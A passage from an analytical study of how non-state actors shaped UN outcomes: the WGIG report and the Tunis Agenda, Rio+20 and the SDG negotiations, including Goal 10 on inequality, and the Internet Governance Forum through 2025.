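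In June the members moved to a château outside Geneva, with 72 hours to finish their report. Don MacLean, a consultant and WGIG member who wrote the group's history for the United Nations ICT Task Force book, reports that the full group readily accepted a proposal for a discussion forum. The group could not agree on who should oversee the naming and addressing system, so four subgroups each wrote a model and the report included all of them. Desai called the models "four equally beautiful brides". The members finished without dissent at about half past one in the morning on 18 June, five months before the summit.

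### What governments copied from the report

Governments adopted WGIG's definition of internet governance in paragraph 34 of the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), changing only the opening words and a capital letter. The group had defined internet governance as "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that governments, business and civil society develop and apply "in their respective roles" and that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The paragraph was already in its final form in the summit draft of 15 November, the last day of negotiations.

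Yoshio Utsumi, who headed both the ITU and the summit's secretariat, had urged WGIG at its first meeting to interpret "internet governance" as narrowly as possible and concentrate on ICANN, but the members rejected that advice. In paragraph 58 of the Tunis Agenda, governments also repeated, nearly word for word, WGIG's statement that internet governance covers more than names and addresses.

But the definition imposed no obligations, and "in their respective roles" left governments free to define those roles. In paragraph 35 they reused the Geneva formula, in which states have policy authority and civil society is important "especially at community level". WGIG had listed 14 roles for civil society, including taking part in policy processes, but governments did not use the list. WSIS Civil Society complained in *Much more could have been achieved* (2005) that governments had used the phrase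 "respective roles" to limit civil society's participation.

The Tunis Agenda also kept some of WGIG's smaller recommendations. WGIG wanted international organisations to ensure that people from developing countries could take part in decisions, and paragraph 52 closely follows the wording of that recommendation. WGIG also asked for specific efforts to deal with these participants' lack of funds, but paragraph 52 does not mention this.

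### The forum and its limits

WGIG proposed the forum because it saw no global body where governments, companies and civil society could discuss internet policy together. Governments accepted most of the functions it suggested but weakened some.

| WGIG's proposal | Tunis Agenda |
| --- | --- |
| Assess whether internet governance follows the summit's principles | Kept almost word for word |
| Help developing countries build expertise | Kept almost word for word |
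| Identify emerging issues and make recommendations | Kept, with recommendations only "where appropriate" |
| Take up issues that nobody else deals with and propose action | Discuss such issues |
| Everyone takes part "on an equal footing" | "Multilateral, multi-stakeholder, democratic and transparent" |
| Avoid duplicating existing institutions | Kept, and the forum is also non-binding, with "no oversight function" and no part in technical operations |

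The result was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and governments asked the Secretary-General to convene its first meeting in 2006. The change on "equal footing" matters because governments used that phrase only about themselves in the Tunis Agenda's section on internet governance.

Several of the limits resemble comments governments had submitted on the report. Canada had wanted the forum to last no more than five years and to stay out of the internet's daily operation. In Tunis, governments excluded the forum from daily operations and asked the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether it should continue. Canada may not have been decisive, since Nominet UK, which runs the .uk domain, had also suggested a five-year limit.

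The European Union's contribution is easier to identify. It had called for a "new co-operation model" that would build on existing structures, with "a special emphasis on the complementarity between all the actors involved". Governments used nearly the same wording in paragraph 73, but applied it to the IGF. A European Commission press release, published by Scoop as *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance*, claimed that the compromise was based largely on EU proposals. That claim is fair for paragraph 73, but most of the forum's functions came from WGIG.

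### What happened to the four oversight models

The four models differed mainly in how much power they would give governments over the naming and addressing system.

| Model | Who would oversee the system | Business and civil society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, linked to the UN, would take over the US role | Advisers |
| 2 | No new body, but perhaps a stronger government committee within ICANN | Equal participants in the forum |
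| 3 | An International Internet Council led by governments | Advisers |
| 4 | A Global Internet Policy Council of governments would appoint a committee to oversee a reformed ICANN | Observers in the council, equal participants in a separate forum |

The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, pointed out in its comments that the four models amounted to only two positions. Model 2 left oversight much as it was, while the other three created a new intergovernmental body.

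The Arab Group then preferred Model 1, and Israel chose Model 2. William Drake, a WGIG member who was then president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, covered the talks for the United Nations ICT Task Force book. According to Drake, Saudi Arabia and Iran helped build a coalition of developing countries behind Model 1, while the EU developed its own proposal from Model 3. Under the EU plan, governments would agree on principles for the system, including rules for changing the root zone file. The United States denounced the plan, and the September preparatory meeting ended without agreement. Drake thought the prospects for a compromise in Tunis were "remote".

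Governments adopted none of the models. The outcome was closest to Model 2, since they created a forum and no new oversight body. WGIG's members had agreed, as one of their principles on oversight, that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role". Governments softened this in paragraph 68, where they recognised that all governments "should have an equal role and responsibility" for internet governance, but the United States kept its authority over the root zone file.

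The models still affected the negotiations by giving delegations specific proposals to support or attack. Drake thought this clarified the disagreement, which is plausible, but it did not bring the two sides closer on who should have the power.

### Where the idea of a forum came from

In their statement after the summit, civil society groups said they had advocated a forum since 2003, but other documents only partly support this claim. The "global multistakeholder entity" in their 2003 declaration was meant to take authority over the root servers, a very different role from hosting discussions. In February, the Internet Governance Caucus (2005) submitted a statement to WGIG that supported giving all affected groups a say but did not ask for a forum.

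There is better evidence for an individual contribution. In a 2004 paper, Drake argued for a forum in which people could examine all the arrangements for governing the internet together. Drake then joined WGIG. MacLean reports that by April 2005 there was a "general feeling" in the group that a forum would be useful. The secretariat asked members about the idea in a questionnaire, and a subgroup wrote the proposal in June. The members modelled the forum on their own open consultations, so their experience of working together probably mattered as much as any earlier paper.

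The proposal came from a group that included government officials, so it was not purely a non-state idea. Civil society claimed its members did much of WGIG's drafting, but the published report does not show who wrote what.

Non-state actors also disagreed about whether to create a forum. BT, the British telecommunications company, preferred existing organisations to do more outreach. VeriSign, an American internet company, and the Internet Society, an association of internet professionals and users, saw no need for a new body. The civil society caucus wanted a forum that could issue recommendations and guidelines. It got part of what it wanted when governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), although much of the internet industry had asked governments not to.

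Governments were more favourable. The African Group, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland supported a forum in their written comments. The Arab Group did too, but said it would not be enough to deal with oversight. The United States encouraged dialogue in "various fora", which could have meant only the existing ones. Drake reports that at the September meeting one government after another supported creating a forum. As the dispute over oversight worsened, the United States backed an Argentine proposal that included a forum.

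### Three days in Tunis

The last round of talks began on Sunday 13 November. Late that night about 100 people agreed on ten points of common ground, according to APC (2005). They did not settle oversight. Over lunch on Monday, David Hendon, the British official who led the EU negotiators, chaired a meeting of European delegates that he remembers as "somewhat despairing".

Hendon had also been a member of WGIG. Hendon writes in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that the only hope was wording that no country already owned and that each side could interpret in its own way. Hendon and a colleague, Martin Boyle, drafted about half a page saying that governments should be able to influence matters of legitimate public policy, that the organisations running the internet should make this possible, and that there should be a forum of the kind WGIG had proposed. Hendon called the first part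 "enhanced cooperation" because the term carried "no hidden baggage".

Boyle took the draft to the American delegation. To reach the other side, Hendon approached Raúl Echeberría, head of the organisation that distributes internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, whom Hendon knew from WGIG. Echeberría consulted the Brazilians, who were speaking informally for the countries opposed to American control. Both delegations said they could possibly agree. Contacts made in the working group therefore helped a non-state member carry an offer between governments.

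A drafting group then added so much that Masood Khan of Pakistan, who chaired the negotiations, compared the text to a Christmas tree. On Tuesday Khan put forward a compromise based mostly on the EU draft, and delegations revised it several times. They reached agreement shortly after ten that night, a conference spokeswoman told RFE/RL. Hendon remembers Iran as the last country to drop its objections.

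### A promise each side could interpret

Paragraphs 69 to 71 of the Tunis Agenda set out enhanced cooperation, a process whose stated purpose was to let governments deal with international internet policy "on an equal footing", without interfering in daily technical operations. The Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, and the relevant organisations were to report on their performance every year. Governments did not create a body to do this work, say how decisions would be made, or set a date for ending American oversight.

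Both sides could therefore accept the paragraphs. The United States had not agreed to give up anything specific, while its opponents had a written commitment to an equal role for all governments. The opponents also gained the IGF, whose mandate included discussion of "critical Internet resources", which covers the naming and addressing system. After the summit, American officials claimed victory, while the EU and others suggested that the forum had only delayed the fight, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tech summit ends with Internet control in question*.

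The IGF let business and civil society take part in discussions but gave them no power over decisions. Enhanced cooperation offered governments the prospect of more power but no institution in which to use it. Civil society welcomed the forum but objected that governments seemed willing to share responsibility for the new policy principles only among themselves and with international organisations. According to BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation a phrase searching for an institution*, governments reaffirmed the commitment to enhanced cooperation in 2024 and 2025 but still did not create an institution for it.

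### Whether the report or the deadlock produced the forum

One explanation for the IGF is that WGIG made a convincing proposal. The best evidence is the wording of the forum's functions, several of which match WGIG's report too closely for coincidence. The timing also fits, because many governments had backed a forum by September, two months before one was needed to rescue the summit. The least developed countries had their own reason to back it, since Drake expected them to be among the main beneficiaries.

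The other explanation is that the forum let the United States and its opponents avoid an open defeat. Before Tunis, Drake presumed that the Americans saw it as a concession they could make while refusing any change to oversight. This was a guess, but it fits their behaviour, since as pressure over oversight increased, they moved from general support for dialogue to backing a plan that included a forum. Some of the larger developing countries had also been lukewarm about the forum at first because they wanted power over policy rather than another place to talk.

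Both explanations are probably right. WGIG largely determined what the forum would do, and the deadlock helps explain why unenthusiastic governments accepted it. Without WGIG, governments might still have created some kind of forum, since the EU also wanted a "platform for policy dialogue in the interest of all governments", but they would have been less likely to open it to everyone or give it the same list of functions. Hendon found it hard to imagine a successful summit without WGIG. Hendon and Drake had both belonged to the group and so had reason to think well of it, but the match between the two texts does not depend on their accounts.

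Several conditions helped WGIG. Governments were deadlocked and had asked the group for proposals. It gave them finished wording months before the summit, for a negotiation that was already planned. The 1999 tourism dialogue also came just before a negotiation, but the drafting group in that negotiation started from a different text.

These conditions were not enough to get any of the oversight models adopted. The models came from the same group, in the same report and for the same negotiation, but WGIG had not agreed on which one to recommend. Even a unanimous recommendation for a Global Internet Council would probably have failed, because it required the United States to give up a power it was determined to keep.

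## Rio+20 and the Sustainable Development Goals, 2011–2026

WGIG had given governments finished wording before the Tunis summit. In 2011, Rio+20's organisers instead invited any organisation, accredited or not, to submit material for the zero draft ahead of the June 2012 conference. The UN received 677 submissions, totalling roughly 7,500 pages, and published them all online. Governments sent about 100, while campaign groups, companies and the other Major Groups sent 493.

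### What the submissions achieved at Rio+20

These figures come from *The Nature of Stakeholder Engagement at Rio+20* (Strandenaes, Ullah and colleagues, 2013), a report by Stakeholder Forum, which had promoted the dialogues at the Commission on Sustainable Development. Stakeholder Forum wrote it under a UN contract with European Union money, and one of the four authors worked for the UN. Stakeholder Forum had also spent two years training and advising the groups whose success it was judging.

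Even so, Strandenaes and colleagues warn in their report against concluding from the number of submissions that non-state actors wrote most of the outcome document, *The Future We Want*. They count 30 to 40 paragraphs in which governments mentioned the Major Groups, civil society or other stakeholders, but add that being mentioned is not the same as having influence. In the document's opening paragraph, governments said they had met "with the full participation of civil society", a phrase that some organisations objected to on the last day.

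The strongest claim of influence concerns the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Colombia's government proposed them, but other delegations were slow to support the idea, and Colombia repeatedly asked NGOs to help keep it on the agenda. In September 2011 a UN conference for civil society in Bonn drew up a first list of themes for the goals, and by the time of the summit most NGOs were lobbying sceptical delegates to accept the proposal. NGOs therefore seem to have helped a government's idea survive. Strandenaes and colleagues also say that most of the Bonn conference's wider list of priorities reached the final text. This is weak evidence of influence, because they do not say which of those priorities governments had already included in their own submissions.

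NGO experts on oceans and food helped delegations write text during the negotiations, and networks working on farming and cities were also pleased with the result. Larger requests were less successful. NGOs and some companies had hoped for a convention on corporate responsibility, but governments agreed only to encourage companies to consider reporting on sustainability, little more than they had asked of companies in Agenda 21.

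Groups that followed the talks from the start were much more positive than those that arrived for the last sessions. The report attributes this to timing, which is plausible because governments had settled the text before the summit opened. But the groups that had worked on the negotiation for two years also had a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

### The ombudsperson for future generations

The World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, wanted the UN to have an ombudsperson to represent the interests of people not yet born. It hoped for several paragraphs and a firm commitment. Governments instead agreed to "consider the need for promoting intergenerational solidarity" and invited the Secretary-General to write a report on the subject.

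Strandenaes and colleagues argue that the text would not have reflected the idea without the World Future Council. They are probably right, since the proposal was unusual and the Council had promoted it throughout. But governments had removed the ombudsperson, who might have troubled them by criticising their decisions in public year after year. They agreed instead to a report, which they could receive once without taking further action.

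### Votes that arrived too late

Brazil, the host, also ran a public consultation called the Rio Dialogues with help from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Sénit's doctoral thesis on participation in the making of the SDGs, *Taking Democracy to the Next Level* (2017), examined how the consultation worked.

More than 10,000 people took part in online discussions of ten topics and submitted over 843 recommendations. Academic facilitators narrowed these to 100. About 55,000 people voted on them from 6 to 15 June 2012, and the most popular recommendation on each topic went forward. Panels in Rio then added 20 more, in front of an audience of about 1,300.

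The organisers presented all 30 recommendations at round tables during the summit, after governments had finished the outcome document. The recommendations went into an annex to the conference report. They could not have changed the negotiated text by that route, however many people had voted. The organisers had also excluded governments from the online discussions to give civil society its own space. One NGO participant called this "a waste of time".

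The voters were also far from representative. Sénit puts the share from the most developed countries at 76% in one chapter and 68% in another, though those countries had 17% of the world's population. Nearly half the voters lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or Australia, while China and India together supplied 1.7%. The winner was the favourite of voters in the most developed countries in nine of the ten topics, but of voters in the least developed group in only five.

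Organised campaigns could also sway the vote. The online campaign group Avaaz asked its supporters to back a recommendation to end fossil-fuel subsidies, and that recommendation then received twice as many votes as any other on any topic.

### How governments drafted the goals

At Rio+20, governments agreed to write a set of SDGs but did not decide what the goals would be. They left that to the Open Working Group, a General Assembly body in which 70 countries shared 30 seats, mostly in pairs and threes. Iran, Japan and Nepal, for example, shared one seat. Ambassadors Macharia Kamau of Kenya and Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary chaired the group and wrote its drafts.

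The group met thirteen times. In the first eight sessions, from March 2013 to February 2014, delegates listened to experts and discussed possible subjects without negotiating. They then worked through successive drafts until July 2014, when they adopted 17 goals and 169 targets. Governments did not reopen the list during the wider negotiations of 2015, so anyone who wanted to change a goal had to do so by July 2014. Their leaders adopted the list in September 2015 as the core of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development.

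Non-state actors had several ways to try to influence the negotiations. From May 2013 they could speak at an hour-long hearing each morning before the governments' session began. A committee of non-state representatives chose 216 speakers over fourteen months. Groups could also hold side events, speak briefly in the formal sessions, upload position papers to a UN website and ask delegates or the co-chairs for private meetings. In May 2014 the UN published a compilation that credited each suggested amendment to the group that had made it, according to IISD (2014), the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

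UNDP and the UN Millennium Campaign launched the MYWorld survey for the general public in December 2012. Respondents picked the six issues out of 16 that would make the most difference to their lives. About nine million people had answered by September 2015, more than 80% of them on paper ballots that volunteers collected in markets, schools and similar places. Unlike the Rio Dialogues, the survey mostly reached people in developing countries, who made up 95% of respondents. But three-quarters of respondents came from Mexico, Nigeria, India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, mainly because partner organisations there had recruited so many volunteers.

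### How Sénit measured influence

Sénit compared drafts, official summaries and position papers, and interviewed 69 people between September 2013 and October 2015, including 42 from civil society, 16 government representatives and 10 UN officials. The study rates four indicators adapted from Betsill and Corell's framework.

| What might have changed | What Sénit found | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
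| How governments framed the issue | They kept treating income inequality as a problem of poverty | Low |
| What key governments wanted | NGOs supplied arguments but rarely changed a large state's position | Moderate |
| The goals and targets | The inequality goal survived, with a weak target | Moderate |
| The rules for later negotiations | NGOs helped secure wider access | High |

The evidence is clearest for the low rating on framing. In March 2014 four Major Groups told delegates that closing the gap between rich and poor meant reducing extreme wealth as well as poverty. In May a broad coalition proposed targets for both the lowest and the highest incomes, with progressive taxes to help meet them. The United States, Canada and Israel, which shared a seat, continued to describe the task as reducing the number of people below national poverty lines, and most other governments took much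 the same view. Sénit's earlier blog post, *What influence does civil society have on the "Agenda 2030"?* (2016), named Brazil, Nicaragua and Spain as exceptions.

The moderate rating for positions looks high. NGOs often helped small delegations work out what they wanted, but Sénit concludes that NGO interventions alone did not shift any key government or bloc. They did give larger states evidence for their arguments. The United States, Canada and Israel cited the MYWorld survey in three sessions to support a goal on good governance, since "an honest and responsive government" had ranked high in every region. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did the same. These governments already favoured the goal, so the survey may have strengthened their case with other delegations without changing their own positions.

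Two limits affect how far Sénit's ratings apply. The study traced only the target on income inequality in detail and relied on interviews for the rest. It also covered only the groups with the most ambitious demands. As with Dany's choice of issues at the Geneva summit, this probably makes civil society as a whole look weaker than it was. This selection also leaves out business entirely, although companies had less to complain about in a text that treated economic growth as the main route out of poverty.

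### The inequality goal, draft by draft

In Sénit's account, the February 2014 draft had a separate goal on equality, which the co-chairs merged into other goals in the drafts for the May and June sessions. NGOs then wrote a joint statement, which 175 organisations signed within 48 hours, and the goal came back. Reports written at the time describe a more complicated sequence.

| Date | Event | Place of inequality |
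| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2013 | Governments choose themes for their sessions | "Promoting equality" is a theme for February 2014 |
| November 2013 | Deborah Rogers of the NGO Initiative for Equality addresses the group | Rogers asks for a separate goal |
| 21 February 2014 | Co-chairs list 19 possible subjects | Separate |
| 18 April | Co-chairs cut the list to 16 | Merged with poverty |
| 5–9 May | The Group of 77 objects | Co-chairs promise to restore it |
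| 2 June | Zero draft with 17 goals | Separate, as Goal 10 |
| 16 June | Co-chairs propose 15 goals | Merged with poverty again |
| 19–24 June | NGOs sign their joint statement | They ask for a separate goal |
| 19 July | Governments adopt 17 goals | Separate, as Goal 10 |

The co-chairs dropped the goal twice and restored it twice, and the first restoration came before the joint statement. On 5 May, Bolivia, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for a separate section on reducing inequality, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014). Tanzania and Tunisia made similar points, and by the end of that week Kamau had agreed to put equality back. Sengupta (2014), in *SDGs*, a dispatch for the campaign group Third World Network, credits repeated pressure from developing countries. The group generally sympathises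 with those countries, but the dates support its account.

The Group of 77 also had its own reasons. Its members wanted the goal to cover inequality between countries, which would place duties on rich states. They feared that targets limited to inequality within countries would put most of the burden on them. NGOs supported both kinds of target, but nothing in these reports suggests that the NGOs had persuaded the bloc.

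The second restoration is harder to explain. When the co-chairs merged the two goals again on 16 June, developing countries objected and several developed countries proposed moving the inequality targets elsewhere. NGOs defended the goal at the morning hearings that week. Their joint statement, *A Stand-Alone Goal on Equality is Essential*, warned governments that the whole agenda might lose public support without a separate goal. The UN's copy gives signing dates of 19 to 24 June and lists 161 entries, three of them for the same Nepalese alliance. The figure of 175 in 48 hours may refer to another version. The list includes Amnesty International and Oxfam alongside dozens of small groups from Cameroon, Bangladesh and Nepal.

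IISD (2014) reported that when delegates met again on 9 July, the first goal was once more only about ending poverty. Sénit's interviewees thought the NGOs had contributed, but also credited the political will of Brazil, Denmark and Norway. The role of Denmark and Norway is notable because much of the opposition came from developed countries, where NGO pressure could have mattered more than in the Group of 77. But the Group of 77 had already forced the co-chairs to retreat once over the same issue, without the statement. NGOs probably made it easier to save the goal in June, but the evidence does not establish the high influence that Sénit assigns them in securing it.

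### A target that a country can meet while the gap grows

The goal's wording allows a closer test because NGOs submitted line-by-line amendments on 16 June. The table compares three requests from their *Coordinated Civil Society Response to Goal 10 on Equality and Related Targets* (2014) with the adopted goal.

| Request | Adopted goal |
| --- | --- |
| The poorest 40% should receive at least as much income, after taxes and benefits, as the richest 10% | Incomes of the poorest 40% should grow faster than the national average |
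| Income per person in the richest countries should be no more than ten times that in the poorest | No such limit |
| "Eliminate" inequalities of opportunity and "minimize" inequalities of outcome | "Ensure equal opportunity and reduce inequalities of outcome" |

Governments met the third request fairly well, adopting a stronger verb for opportunity than for outcomes, as the NGOs had suggested. But a delegation could easily have thought of that distinction itself, and no source identifies who proposed it.

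The income target moved no closer to what the NGOs wanted. The zero draft already included faster growth among the poorest 40%, and governments later added only that countries should achieve it "progressively". The approach probably came from the World Bank, which had adopted income growth among the poorest 40% as its measure of "shared prosperity" in 2013. The April draft used that phrase in the heading of its section on poverty. Brazil and Nicaragua also failed to get a stronger target, under which the incomes of the poorest 25% would have outpaced the average by a stated percentage.

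An invented example shows how little the adopted target requires. It assumes that the population stays the same.

| Group | Income at the start | Income a year later | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest 40% | 20 | 20.6 | 3% |
| Middle 50% | 50 | 49.9 | −0.2% |
| Richest 10% | 30 | 31.5 | 5% |
| Whole country | 100 | 102 | 2% |

The country meets the target because the incomes of the poorest 40% grew by 3%, faster than the average of 2%. Yet the richest 10% increased their share of income from 30% to almost 31%, and the gap between them and the poorest 40% widened. The NGOs' version would have required the poorest 40% to receive at least 31.5 instead of 20.6. Most countries would probably have failed that test, which helps explain why governments did not adopt the NGOs' version.

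The deadline weakens the target further because, as Sénit points out, inequality could keep rising until 2029 before a government had to act.

### How the climate goal survived

Climate change was also on the co-chairs' first list, but few governments wanted a goal on it. In March 2014 only Bangladesh, Bhutan and the group of least developed countries firmly supported one. Mexico, Peru and the Solomon Islands joined them in April. By June the United States, Germany, France and several others had moved from opposition to neutrality, according to Sénit.

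That month the co-chairs tried to combine climate with sustainable consumption and production. Delegates rejected the merger, and Kamau offered them a choice between a separate climate goal, a different merger and no goal. The question was still open in the last session, which ran a day late. In the final hours South Korea, Egypt, Spain and others supported a separate goal, and the Group of 77 followed as a bloc. Large countries including Japan, China, India and Brazil said they could accept it.

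One person who followed the talks said the trades behind these moves had little to do with climate. They might have concerned the choice of the next Secretary-General, or Egypt's hope for a seat on the Security Council. This is only an impression, and the details may be wrong. But a shift by so many countries in a few hours looks much more like bargaining between governments than a response to a speech or a position paper.

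Sénit nevertheless lists climate among the goals that civil society helped to secure, based on one interviewee's account. NGOs may have helped keep climate in the drafts long enough for governments to bargain over it. Its place on the February list mattered because the co-chairs would have found it very hard to introduce a new goal in July.

### Private meetings and morning hearings

In Sénit's interviews, delegates and NGOs agreed that the morning hearings had very little effect and that personal contact was what counted. Sénit had instead expected formal and open channels to give civil society the most influence. A government representative said that NGOs persuade a delegate "when you take them for a coffee, sit down with them". A lobbyist described going up to negotiators after they had spoken, offering ideas that supported their position and gradually earning their trust.

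Opportunities for such contact were frequent. Kőrösi estimated that about 80% of the group's meetings took place between its official sessions. The hearings were also badly timed, because governments were coordinating with their allies at the same time.

Early contact worked better than late contact, as Sénit had expected. In the first eight sessions, many delegations did not yet know what they wanted and picked up ideas from NGOs. A participant traced the goal on cities to papers that the Communitas coalition supplied in this period. That may overstate the coalition's role, since governments had made cities a theme of their discussions in April 2013. By spring 2014, many delegates had instructions from their capitals and could not change position even if an argument convinced them.

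This way of working favours those who can afford to stay in New York. Only the about 4,000 NGOs with UN consultative status could take part, and few could attend every month. Even at the hearings, 64% of speakers came from the most developed countries and a quarter lived in New York. One EU grant brought six to eight people from developing countries to a session. An organiser for indigenous peoples said their group could bring one or two people, while the women's group brought ten to twenty. Another participant described a small-scale farmer from Africa who might win a speaking slot, talk for three minutes and go home without knowing a single delegate.

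*Leaving no one behind* (2020), the published version of this research, calls the problem a "democracy–influence paradox", in which the people best placed to influence a text are rarely the most representative.

Some caution is needed because many of the people Sénit interviewed were professional lobbyists, who may overrate the methods they know best. Of the 42 interviewees from civil society, 29 worked for organisations based in the North. The statement on inequality also does not fit the pattern. It came in the last weeks of the process, was open to any group that wanted to sign, and drew most of its support from outside the usual circle in New York. Yet Sénit credits it with a greater effect on a goal than any other intervention.

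Strandenaes and colleagues also give formal access more credit. They argue that at Rio+20, where the Major Groups took part in preparatory meetings under the same arrangements as governments, delegates became more willing to listen to them and use their material. The local authorities and farmers reported this themselves. The two findings are compatible, because even if formal speeches have no effect, lobbyists still need formal access to the building to meet delegates informally.

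### A door closed for one day

Sénit's highest rating concerns the rules for later negotiations. In March 2013, the Major Groups proposed an advisory body for the Open Working Group. The co-chairs did not accept all of the proposal, but they let non-state actors see and comment on drafts, meet members regularly and observe the sessions. Governments had already promised at Rio+20 that the process would be "open to all stakeholders", so the Major Groups were asking them to keep that promise.

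That commitment needed defending on 16 June 2014, when the co-chairs moved the talks into informal session so that delegates could go through the draft line by line. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) records that Germany, Ireland and Sweden said civil society had to be able to participate. Officials nevertheless asked NGO representatives, many of whom had paid a good deal to be in New York, to leave the room.

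The next morning the NGOs gave the co-chairs a protest letter with many signatures. The co-chairs attributed the exclusion to "confusion" and let them back in, although the talks stayed off the UN's webcast. This is one of the better-documented successes of the negotiation because Sengupta's account records the request, its recipients and their response, which came only a day later. Support from three governments must have helped.

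After the group finished, NGOs wrote to the President of the General Assembly to ask that the 2015 negotiations be at least as open. The Assembly decided that those talks would build on the group's practices. Sénit reads this as a lasting change in what the UN considers normal. The decision was a gain over the Assembly's usual practice, but it applied to only one negotiation, and governments would have to make it again for the next.

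### What the High-level Political Forum can do with a review

The High-level Political Forum, which replaced the Commission on Sustainable Development, reviews progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Its rules let the Major Groups attend official meetings, see documents, speak, submit written contributions and make recommendations, but only governments make decisions, as in the Commission. The rules also recognise foundations, universities, volunteer groups and people with disabilities as participants.

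Sénit counts these rules among the gains from the SDG negotiations, but the General Assembly adopted them in 2013, when the Open Working Group had barely begun its work. At Rio+20, many NGOs had lobbied unsuccessfully for a powerful Council on Sustainable Development. Governments had agreed instead that the new forum would build on the Commission's arrangements for participation. One interviewee said that a few Major Group representatives and sympathetic diplomats had worked out the key paragraphs together. Non-state actors may well have influenced the forum's rules, but through Rio+20 and its immediate aftermath rather than the SDG negotiations.

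The forum meets each July, when some governments present voluntary reviews of their own progress and non-state actors can comment. Ministers also issue a declaration, but ambassadors negotiate most of it in the weeks before the session. If an NGO criticizes a country's review in July, the criticism therefore comes too late to shape the declaration adopted at the same meeting. It can still embarrass the government or appear in a summary that is not negotiated.

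The ambassadors could in principle draw on the reviews for the declaration in other ways, by looking for common problems in the written reports that governments submit some weeks ahead or by using the previous year's discussion. Neither happens automatically, and a government that has volunteered for a review has little reason to want its shortcomings in a negotiated text. The 1999 tourism dialogue took place before delegates began drafting, so its chair could send them a letter. At the forum, drafting comes before the discussion, so a group that wants a sentence in the declaration does better to approach the ambassadors in May than to speak in July.

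After 2015, organisations could also take part through partnerships, which governments included in Goal 17. The UN keeps an online register in which organisations describe their own projects. As with the Johannesburg partnerships, an entry shows that an organisation made a commitment but not whether it kept it.

### Whether the goals changed what governments did

Research on the goals' political effects offers little evidence that a hard-won paragraph leads to new policy. Sénit, Okereke and colleagues, in *Inclusiveness*, searched for articles published between 2015 and 2020 on whether the goals had helped vulnerable groups and the poorest countries. They found 793 articles, used only the 40 that were relevant enough, and added official reports and their own research.

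They looked for changes in governments' language, in their norms and policies, and in their institutions, and found that language had changed the most. Governments and international bodies widely adopted the promise to "leave no one behind", but there was little evidence that the goals had produced new norms or policies to advance the recognition of vulnerable groups.

Many policies that governments linked to the goals predated them. India's best-known programmes for the rights and dignity of women and girls began before 2015, and its spending on women's development fell in the year after governments adopted the goals. Several studies gave the UN's legally binding 2006 convention more credit than the goals for disability policies. The goals also call for public access to information, and at least 27 countries adopted laws on it after 2015. But 127 countries already had such laws, and the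 newer ones often followed years of domestic campaigning.

The review's evidence ends early in a 15-year agenda, and some effects may have taken longer to appear. It also covers groups for whom the goals were only one of several international commitments. On migration, Sénit and colleagues found that the goals had at best drawn attention to the subject and helped settle how governments collect data on it, while most of the substance came from earlier work by the International Organization for Migration and similar bodies.

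## The Internet Governance Forum and the review that made it permanent, 2006–2025

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which governments created in Tunis, first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone can register. The UN Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group of officials, company staff, campaigners, academics and engineers. Its members choose the themes and pick workshops from public proposals. A small secretariat in Geneva runs the forum on donations.

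Nobody negotiates a text at the IGF, so researchers have no drafts to compare with what participants asked for. Organisers publish session reports and summaries, which no government has to accept. A discussion at the IGF affects policy only if a ministry, a company or another UN body later acts differently because of it. Participants often say this happens, but some of their claims are much easier to check than others.

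### What others did with the discussions

The spread of national and regional forums is the best-documented effect. Governments counted more than 170 of them in the 2025 review, and plenty of evidence besides the IGF's own statements confirms that they exist. The French domain registry Afnic helps organise the French one. *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 Outcomes Document* (Carvell, 2025) reports that the European forum, EuroDIG, held a webinar in November 2025 on the draft UN resolution that would decide the IGF's future. But the number of forums shows only that people found the format worth copying, not that they influenced policy. The Kenya ICT Action Network did influence national policy, but it was founded two years before the first IGF.

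The dates don't support the general claim, also made by the IGF's supporters, that it helped to spread internet exchange points. These let local networks pass traffic directly to each other instead of sending it abroad and back. Kenya's exchange point was running by 2002, and from 2012 the African Union and the Internet Society ran their own programme to train people to set up exchanges across the continent. Engineers probably picked up advice at IGF workshops, but to show that the IGF was responsible for a particular exchange, the exchange's founders would have to explain what they learned at the forum that they could not have learned elsewhere.

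Since 2014 the IGF has also organised "best practice forums", which work between the annual meetings and write papers on subjects such as spam and cybersecurity. There is little independent evidence that regulators use these papers. In July 2025 the EU (2025), one of the IGF's strongest supporters, proposed that UN officials should receive the IGF's conclusions and report every year on how they had used them. It also wanted simpler documents and a director to follow them up. The proposal suggests that UN agencies were not already using the IGF's work regularly. Governments did not adopt the reporting duty, and only called on UN bodies to take the IGF's outcomes into account.

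The personal contacts people make at the IGF are its hardest effect to check and may be the most important. Contacts made in WGIG had helped the negotiators in Tunis, and people who meet at the IGF every year could benefit in the same way. In one well-documented case, the diplomats drafting the UN's review of the information summit held an open consultation at the IGF in Norway in June 2025. The Internet Governance Forum (2025) wrote to them afterwards, through its advisory bodies, urging them to recognise the "clear calls from the community" for a permanent forum. The IGF did help people reach UN drafters in that case, but the subject was the IGF itself.

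### Whether the forum should make recommendations

Governments had allowed the IGF to make recommendations "where appropriate", but its organisers never set up a procedure for agreeing on them. In 2010 the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up on the information summit, created a working group on improving the forum. The Commission's officers at first admitted only governments to the group, but let in business, civil society and technical organisations after they protested.

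Some members, including India, wanted the IGF to produce policy advice that governments could use elsewhere. They argued that without it, developing countries were paying to attend a conference that changed nothing. Opponents replied that people speak freely at the IGF because they don't have to defend a national position or a company's interests in a negotiated text. If participants had to agree on wording, governments would probably claim the final say, and the engineers and companies that run the internet might stay away.

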